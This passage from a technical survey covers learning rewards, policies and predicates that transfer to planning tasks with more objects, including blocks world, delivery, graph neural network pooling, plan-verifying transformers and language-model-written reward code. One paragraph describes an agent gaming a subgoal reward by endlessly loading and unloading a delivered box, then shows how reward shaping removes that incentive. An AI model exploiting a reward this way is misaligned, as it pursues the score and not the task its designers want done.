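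Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, learn a policy instead of a function to descend. Each rule has a condition on some features and a list of changes that the next action should bring about. To clear a particular block x in the blocks world, two features are enough: whether the gripper holds a block, and the number n of blocks above x. The policy consists of two rules:

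- If the gripper is empty and n > 0, choose any action that fills the gripper and lowers n.
- If the gripper is full and n > 0, choose any action that empties the gripper and leaves n unchanged.

The second rule prevents the agent from putting the block back on the tower, which would raise n. Neither rule refers to any block other than x, so the policy is the same for a tower of four blocks and one of forty.

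Rules of this kind can fail because they omit a feature that seems irrelevant. In a delivery task on a grid, the rule "if you are away from the package, get closer to it" is wrong if the policy also uses the distance to the destination. By definition, any feature the rule does not mention must stay the same. Most steps towards the package change the distance to the destination, so the rule forbids them. The correct version explicitly allows that distance to rise, fall or stay the same.

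The learning program needs no demonstrations. It uses the sample instances to select both the good steps and the simplest features that separate them from bad ones. It accepts plans up to twice as long as the shortest, because many domains have no compact optimal policy. The theorem about the program covers the sample instances and the same instances with other starting states, but not larger instances.

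Bonet and Geffner's 2025 experiments produced policies for 20 of 34 domains. The theorem about first-order rules in *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* covers problems of any size, but it assumes that the parts of the goal are independent. A truck with fuel for one journey violates this assumption, because delivering ten boxes first makes it impossible to deliver the eleventh.

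### Subgoals as intrinsic rewards

Policies over features also suggest a reward that is easier to plan for. Hector Geffner treats subgoals as intrinsic rewards, which an agent receives for making progress, in addition to the task's own reward. In the delivery task, the subgoal could be "the number of undelivered boxes has fallen". This subgoal is lifted, so a program can learn it with three boxes and use it with fifty.

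Such a subgoal reduces how far ahead an agent has to plan, but it can make the plan longer. Suppose fifty boxes and a truck are in London, and all the boxes have to go to Paris. An agent that plans for "every box is in Paris" has to look 101 actions ahead before it sees any reward, because it takes fifty actions to load the boxes, one to drive and fifty to unload. An agent that plans only for the next subgoal loads one box, drives, unloads it and returns for another. It never looks more than four actions ahead, however many boxes there are, but it needs 199 actions in total instead of 101.

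Rewarding a subgoal can also change the objective. If the agent receives 1 whenever the number of undelivered boxes falls, it can finish the task and then load and unload a delivered box forever. With γ = 0.9, this adds about 4.7 to the discounted return, while leaving the boxes alone adds nothing. Reward shaping, which RCSI uses for a different purpose, removes this incentive. Let u(s) be the number of undelivered boxes in state s, and let the agent receive u(s) − 0.9u(s′) when it moves from state s to state s′. Once all boxes are delivered, loading one gives a reward of −0.9, and unloading it a step later gives 1, which is discounted to 0.9. The two rewards cancel, so the agent gains nothing by loading and unloading the box.

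### Learning the reward or the policy

The usual argument for learning a reward instead of a policy is that a reward describes only what the agent should achieve, while a policy also depends on how the agent's actions work. If a new task has the same objective but different actions, the reward remains valid, but the policy may not. Suppose a haulier replaces her truck with one that holds only two boxes. The reward "every box is at its destination" still describes what she wants, but the policy "load every box, then drive" no longer works if she has more than two boxes.

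This argument concerns changes in the actions and does not automatically extend to changes in the number of objects. Munzer and colleagues compared the rewards their program learned with policies learned directly from the demonstrations. The two transferred equally well to other numbers of blocks, and the reward did better only when the researchers changed the effects of the actions. In the blocks world, moving a block works the same way however many blocks there are, so adding blocks does not change the lifted description of the actions. A lifted policy such as "put any block that is on another block on the floor" therefore stays correct, and the reward has no advantage over it.

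Size can still affect a policy when the number of objects grows but some resource does not. If a truck holds five boxes, the policy "load every box, then drive" works for orders of one to five boxes and fails at six. The rules of the domain are the same, but the truck's capacity didn't matter for the smaller orders. In such tasks, a reward should transfer better than a policy. The blocks world has no such resource, so the experiments of Munzer and colleagues could not have shown this difference.

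Neither choice removes the ambiguity of training with only one number of objects. The four-block demonstrations that fit both "unstack" rewards also fit two policies, one that stops when four blocks are clear and one that stops when no block is on another. With five blocks, the first policy fails in the same way as the mistaken reward.

An agent with a transferred reward still has to find out how to earn it, so it needs a planner that can cope with the larger task. A transferred policy with a few rules avoids this planning, because the agent can choose its next action by evaluating some features of the current state. The two planners in the shop experiments failed at fewer than ten shops. With 15 boxes, Sanner and Boutilier's program had the right objective but earned nothing, because its approximate value function did not reach far enough ahead.

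The reward is still useful to an agent that follows a policy. Finding a good plan for fifty boxes may be infeasible, but checking whether a plan delivered all fifty takes one pass over the final state. A designer can test a policy learned on five boxes by running it on a simulated order of fifty and using the reward to see whether it succeeds. This test is reliable only if the reward is correct for fifty boxes. If the reward and the policy were both learned from the same five-box demonstrations, the policy may stop after five deliveries and the reward may count that as success.

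## When the predicates are not given

The methods described so far start from states that already record which boxes are in Paris and which blocks are clear. A robot starts from camera images or position measurements, so it needs a classifier, a program that decides for each object whether a predicate such as "delivered" holds. Classifiers make mistakes, and a quantified reward applies the same classifier to every object in a class, so larger classes create more opportunities for error.

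### One classifier, many objects

Suppose a classifier for "delivered" is right about 99% of boxes, whether or not they have arrived, and its errors on different boxes are independent. If all n boxes have arrived, "all delivered" comes out true only if the classifier is right about every box, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. This is 0.95 for 5 boxes but only 0.37 for 100, so an agent that has delivered all 100 boxes gets no reward about 63% of the time.

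| What has happened | Condition | Judged true with 5 boxes | Judged true with 100 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes have arrived | all | 95% | 37% |
| All but one have arrived | all | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| No box has arrived | some | 4.9% | 63% |
| All boxes have arrived | at least four fifths | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Exactly four fifths have arrived | at least four fifths | 96% | 52% |

Under "all", the usual error is to reject a complete order. Accepting an order with one missing box is rare, because the classifier has to be wrong about that box and right about all the others. Under "some", the usual error is to reward an agent that has delivered nothing. With more boxes, "at least four fifths" becomes more reliable if the agent delivers well over the minimum, but its accuracy gets close to 50% if the agent delivers exactly the minimum.

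The average is less sensitive to these errors. When every box has arrived, its expected value is 0.99 at both sizes, and its standard deviation falls from about 0.04 with 5 boxes to 0.01 with 100. However, replacing "all" with the average also changes the objective.

To keep "all" at 95% with a hundred boxes, the classifier can make only about one error in 2,000 boxes. If errors in different images were independent, a majority vote over three images of each box would make "all" right 97% of the time. But if the classifier learned from red boxes and fails on blue ones, more images of a blue box do not help. Errors that share a cause can also make "all" more reliable than independent errors would. If poor light makes the classifier wrong about every box in 1% of images, and it is right about every box in the rest, it recognises a complete order 99% of the time, however many boxes there are.

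### Inventing predicates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, describe a program called UniPred that learns predicates and their classifiers from demonstrations. Foundation models are large neural networks trained on broad data, such as language models. In the main example, a robot has to put all the toys on a table into a box and then wipe the table. UniPred works as follows:

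1. A language model proposes a predicate and lists its effects: which types of action make it true, which make it false and which leave it unchanged.
2. The program trains a classifier to match this list. The classifier's output has to change whenever a demonstrated action should change the predicate, and stay the same otherwise, so nobody has to label the images.
3. If the classifier cannot match the list, the effects were probably wrong. The program sends the language model a score, and the model proposes new effects.
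4. From the predicates that pass, the program selects a set that lets a planner reproduce the demonstrated plans with little search.

In step 4, the program also tries negated and quantified versions of the predicates it has selected. One of them is "no toy is on the table", which must hold before the robot wipes the table, or the robot would sweep the toys away. Earlier programs could not use this condition because they required each type of action to have the same effects every time, and picking up a toy makes the condition true only if that toy was the last one on the table. UniPred applies an action's effects to the basic atoms only, then works out the quantified conditions from the result, so the condition covers any number of toys.

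Wang, Li and colleagues trained UniPred on small tasks and tested it on larger ones. The table compares it with IVNTR, an earlier program that searches for the effects without a language model, and with two neural networks that imitate the demonstrated actions. Each cell gives the success rate on training-sized tasks, then on larger ones.

| Domain | Objects in training, then in testing | UniPred | IVNTR | Graph neural network | Transformer |
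|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 2 satellites and 2 targets, then 3 of each | 99.6%, 95.2% | 99.2%, 94.0% | 92.4%, 11.6% | 75.2%, 4.4% |
| Blocks | 4–5 blocks, then 6–7 | 99.2%, 81.6% | 99.2%, 73.2% | 89.2%, 38.8% | 34.4%, 16.8% |
| Simulated table cleaning | 2 toys, then 3 | 96.0%, 93.4% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

In the first two domains, the programs with predicates kept over 70% of their success rate on the larger tasks, while the imitating networks kept less than half of theirs. The larger tasks added only a few objects. In table cleaning, they also had new starting states, such as a robot already holding something.

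Most of UniPred's drop on larger tasks in the blocks domain must come from problems other than independent errors on single blocks, such as unfamiliar arrangements or a search that ran out of time. If each block independently added the same chance of failure, the success rate would fall only from 99.2% with four or five blocks to about 98.8% with six or seven. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures on a real robot to misclassified atoms in states unlike those in the demonstrations.

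In UniPred, the designer supplies the predicates that appear in the goal, and the program invents others that help it plan, so the objective itself is not learned. If a learned classifier determined whether the goal was met, its errors would affect the reward as well as the plan.

### Rewards over a graph of objects

An agent can also learn a reward from the objects' positions without naming any predicates. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that watches an expert arrange a few shapes once and then has to reach the same goal from a different layout. If the triangle ends up between the circle and the square, the agent can't tell from the demonstration whether the expert wanted it between them, close to both, or only close to the square.

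Their method, graph-based equivalence mappings (GEM), represents the goal as a graph. Its nodes are the objects, and an edge joins two objects if their relation matters. The reward is

R(s, G) = (1/|E|) Σ r(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the edges E of the graph G, xᵢ describes the position, angle, shape and colour of object i, and r is a neural network that scores a pair of objects.

The program starts with an edge between every two objects. It fits r to the demonstration with adversarial IRL, which trains a reward to separate the expert's states from those that the agent currently produces. This reward fits the demonstration but also penalises unfamiliar states, including other ways of achieving the goal. The program then improves it in a loop:

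1. It proposes a change to the graph. It can add or remove an edge, or assume that the distance or the direction between two joined objects does not matter.
2. It retrains r on altered copies of states it has already scored. If direction does not matter for an edge, for example, it moves one object around the other and keeps the same reward. These alterations are the equivalence mappings.
3. It constructs a state with a high reward under the new version and a low one under the old version, and asks the user whether this state is acceptable.
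4. If the answer is yes, it keeps the change. Otherwise it drops the change and stores the state as a bad example.

To find out whether the square matters, the program removes the square's edges, moves the square far away and asks about the result.

Netanyahu and colleagues tested GEM on nine tasks in a two-dimensional physics simulator. In eight of them, a simulated user answered the questions. The reward learned from the demonstration alone failed in the new layouts, but adding the user's answers improved it greatly. ReQueST, an earlier method that also uses questions about states, did not learn rewards that generalised across the tasks. In the ninth task, three people each answered 30 questions. GEM performed well in the new layout and correctly identified that only the distance between two circles mattered.

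The tasks had three or four objects, and Netanyahu and colleagues report no test in which the number changed after the demonstration. The network r can score any pair, but the graph is ground because its edges join particular objects. A new object has no edges until the program makes queries about it, just as box4 had no weight. Four objects have 6 possible edges and fifty have 1,225, so querying every edge becomes impractical. Netanyahu and colleagues suggest ruling out edges between objects that are far apart. For laying a table for four, they also suggest learning the arrangement of one place setting and then treating each setting as a single node.

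GEM also mixes an average with a sum, which causes the distortion in the vase example. In a new layout, the agent maximises R minus 0.02 for every unit of distance that each object moves. Suppose satisfying a relation raises its score from 0 to 1. With two relations, satisfying one adds 0.5 to R, which justifies moving an object up to 25 units. With twenty, it adds 0.05 and justifies only 2.5 units, so the agent may leave distant objects where they are.

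### Message passing and pooling

A graph neural network applies the same learned functions to every object, so it does not need a separate decision about each new pair. Each object i starts with a list of numbers hᵢ that encodes its type and properties. In each round, it receives a message from every object it is related to, combines the messages and updates its numbers:

new hᵢ = f( hᵢ, AGG of m(hⱼ) over all neighbours j of i ).

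After the last round, the network computes the reward as

R = g( POOL of hᵢ over all objects i ).

The functions f, m and g are learned. AGG and POOL are aggregators such as the sum, mean or maximum. They accept any number of inputs and ignore their order, so the reward is defined for any number of objects and does not depend on their names.

In the delivery task, suppose an edge joins each box to its city, and Paris is marked. After one round, the network can give each box in Paris the value 1 and every other object 0. Pooling with a sum then gives the number of boxes in Paris, and pooling with a maximum gives 1 if any box is in Paris and 0 otherwise. Pooling with a mean gives the fraction of all objects, including the truck and the cities, that are boxes in Paris.

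The choice of pooling can therefore make a reward wrong at a new size. An instance with three boxes, one truck and two cities has six objects, so the mean is 0.5 when the order is complete. A network that learns "complete" as "a mean of at least 0.5" is right on this instance. With fifty boxes and the same truck and cities, it classifies an order as complete after 27 deliveries, because 27/53 is just over 0.5. A network that pools with a sum can make a similar mistake by learning "a sum of at least three".

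The aggregator used in each round determines which classes the network can pick out. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) matches several types of network with concept languages.

| Aggregation | Equivalent language |
|---|---|
| Records which messages arrive, but not how many | ALC, a basic concept language with complement, intersection, ∃R.C and ∀R.C |
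| Counts equal messages up to a fixed limit | ALCQ, which adds "related to at least k members of C" |
| Counts up to a limit, and also combines information from all objects | ALCQ with a role that relates every object to every other |
| Counts up to a limit, for both neighbours and non-neighbours | C² |

The second type can express "a city with at least three boxes", which the core concept grammar could not. But even C² cannot distinguish the delivery state with loaded trucks in the right cities from the one with loaded trucks in the wrong cities, so all four types give both states the same reward. The number of rounds also limits how far information travels, much as a fixed length limits a nested concept. A network with three rounds cannot detect a misplaced block four places down a tower.

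Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, show that how aggregators rank in expressive power depends on whether a single network must work for graphs of every size. If each size can have its own network, the mean is more expressive than the maximum, because it can express conditions such as "at least half of the neighbours", but less expressive than the sum. If a single network must work for every size, the mean is the least expressive of the three, provided that the network's functions are continuous and its final decision compares a number with a threshold. This result concerns properties definable in MSO, a broad logic.

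Size transfer is the second case, since it means using one network at several sizes. Here, networks that aggregate with a mean cannot express properties that alternate "some" and "every", such as "the company has some truck on which every box is bound for Paris". If one of a truck's n boxes is bound elsewhere, the truck's mean changes by only 1/n, so as n grows, a continuous function gives almost the same output for that truck as for one with every box bound for Paris.

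### Transformers that check plans

A designer can use a reward to test whether a policy learned on five boxes also delivers fifty. A neural network that does this checking has to work on plans with more objects than its training examples contained. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyses when transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can be expected to do so. The network receives an initial state, a plan and a goal, and has to determine whether every action is possible and the plan reaches the goal.

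The answer depends on how the designer writes the actions. Call a domain well-formed if every effect of an action really changes something, so that no action adds an atom that is already true or deletes one that is already false. The delivery domain is well-formed if loading and unloading always succeed and no truck drives to the city it is already in. Additions and deletions of an atom must then alternate, so the atom is true exactly when

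(1 if it was true at the start, otherwise 0) + additions − deletions = 1.

A transformer can do this counting with its attention mechanism, which combines information from all earlier positions in the sequence. It also has to match the objects in an action with those in an atom, which it can do by comparing their names without memorising them.

Counting fails if actions can have no effect. Suppose a plan adds red to a bag twice and then removes it once. There are two additions and one deletion, but the bag contains no red, because the second addition changed nothing. The network instead has to find the last action that affected the atom, which transformers are known to learn poorly for long sequences.

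Sarrof and colleagues prove that a transformer can be expected to generalise to longer plans and more objects if the domain is well-formed or its actions never delete anything. They also prove that this fails for some other domains. The proof assumes an idealised form of training that picks the simplest network consistent with all short inputs. It covers networks that answer without writing out intermediate steps.

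In the experiments, a small transformer learned from plans of up to 100 actions. The table gives its accuracy when the plans stayed at 100 actions and only the number of objects grew. Half of the plans were valid, so guessing would give 50%.

| Domain | Objects | Well-formed version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in bags | 13 | 99.98% | 80.2% (actions may have no effect) |
| | 14 | 99.98% | 71.7% |
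| | 15 | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| Robot with grippers | 81–100 | 100% | 99.5% (actions never delete) |
| | 101–120 | 100% | 98.2% |
| | 121–140 | 100% | 96.2% |

The results match the theory, but the increase in size from training to testing is modest. Under Sarrof and colleagues' rules for generating instances, training plans had up to about ten objects in the first domain. In the second, they could have almost 130, so only the top of the tested range exceeded the training sizes. The network had also seen every object name during training, because each instance drew its names at random from a fixed list.

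The well-formed condition is common in practice. Sarrof and colleagues checked the ten domains of a 2023 planning competition by hand, and seven met it. A designer can sometimes rewrite a domain to meet it. In the puzzle Lights Out, where pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, the network did no better than chance when one action covered all cases. It was almost perfect when each combination of lights had its own action, but this required 512 action types for a five-by-five grid.

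The goals in these experiments are lists of ground atoms, so "every box is in Paris" would appear as fifty separate atoms if there were fifty boxes. The experiments do not test whether a transformer can apply a quantified goal to a larger class.

### Goals written as programs

A program can also serve as the objective. Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent scored single-player games and translated the games into a small programming language. They built a model that writes new games in the same language. Human evaluators could not distinguish the model's games from human ones when both came from the same regions of program space.

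Programs suit such goals because they can combine conditions, counts and scores. For example, "one point for every ball in the bin" takes one line that counts over the class of balls, and that line stays the same when more balls are added. The evaluators judged whether the games seem human, so their judgements don't show whether a game's scoring still matches its inventor's intention in a room with fifty balls.

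In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes the reward as code after seeing demonstrations. An evolutionary search keeps the programs that best separate expert behaviour from bad examples, and the language model revises them. The tests use BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions, and cover both rewards for single tasks and one general reward that takes the instruction as an input. Agents trained on the resulting code learned successful policies. The analyses vary the number of demonstrations and compare the learned rewards with the true one, but neither isolates the effect of adding objects.

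A reward written as code is not necessarily lifted, since the code can refer to box1 to box5 by name. Even lifted code can be wrong, because demonstrations with five boxes fit both "at least five boxes are in Paris" and "every box is in Paris". A language model may be more likely to write "every" because people often state goals that way. That tendency would come from its training text, so the model could also write "every" when the expert wants exactly five boxes in Paris.

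Automatic checks can catch some errors in generated programs. In *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) have a language model write policies whose features come from a rich concept language. A verifier then examines every behaviour the policy allows on the training tasks. If the policy fails, the verifier returns either a state where the policy permits no action or a loop that never reaches the goal. Another program uses these failures to suggest new features, and the language model revises the policy. In 14 of 15 domains, the final policy passed the check on all training tasks and solved all the larger or otherwise new test tasks.

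The language includes role composition, which the policy for Logistics uses to check whether a package or vehicle is in the package's destination city. The language model could therefore build the relation that designers previously had to add by hand. The starting predicates and the goal were still given. The verifier needs that goal to decide whether a policy has failed, so the same check cannot establish whether a learned goal is what the user intended.
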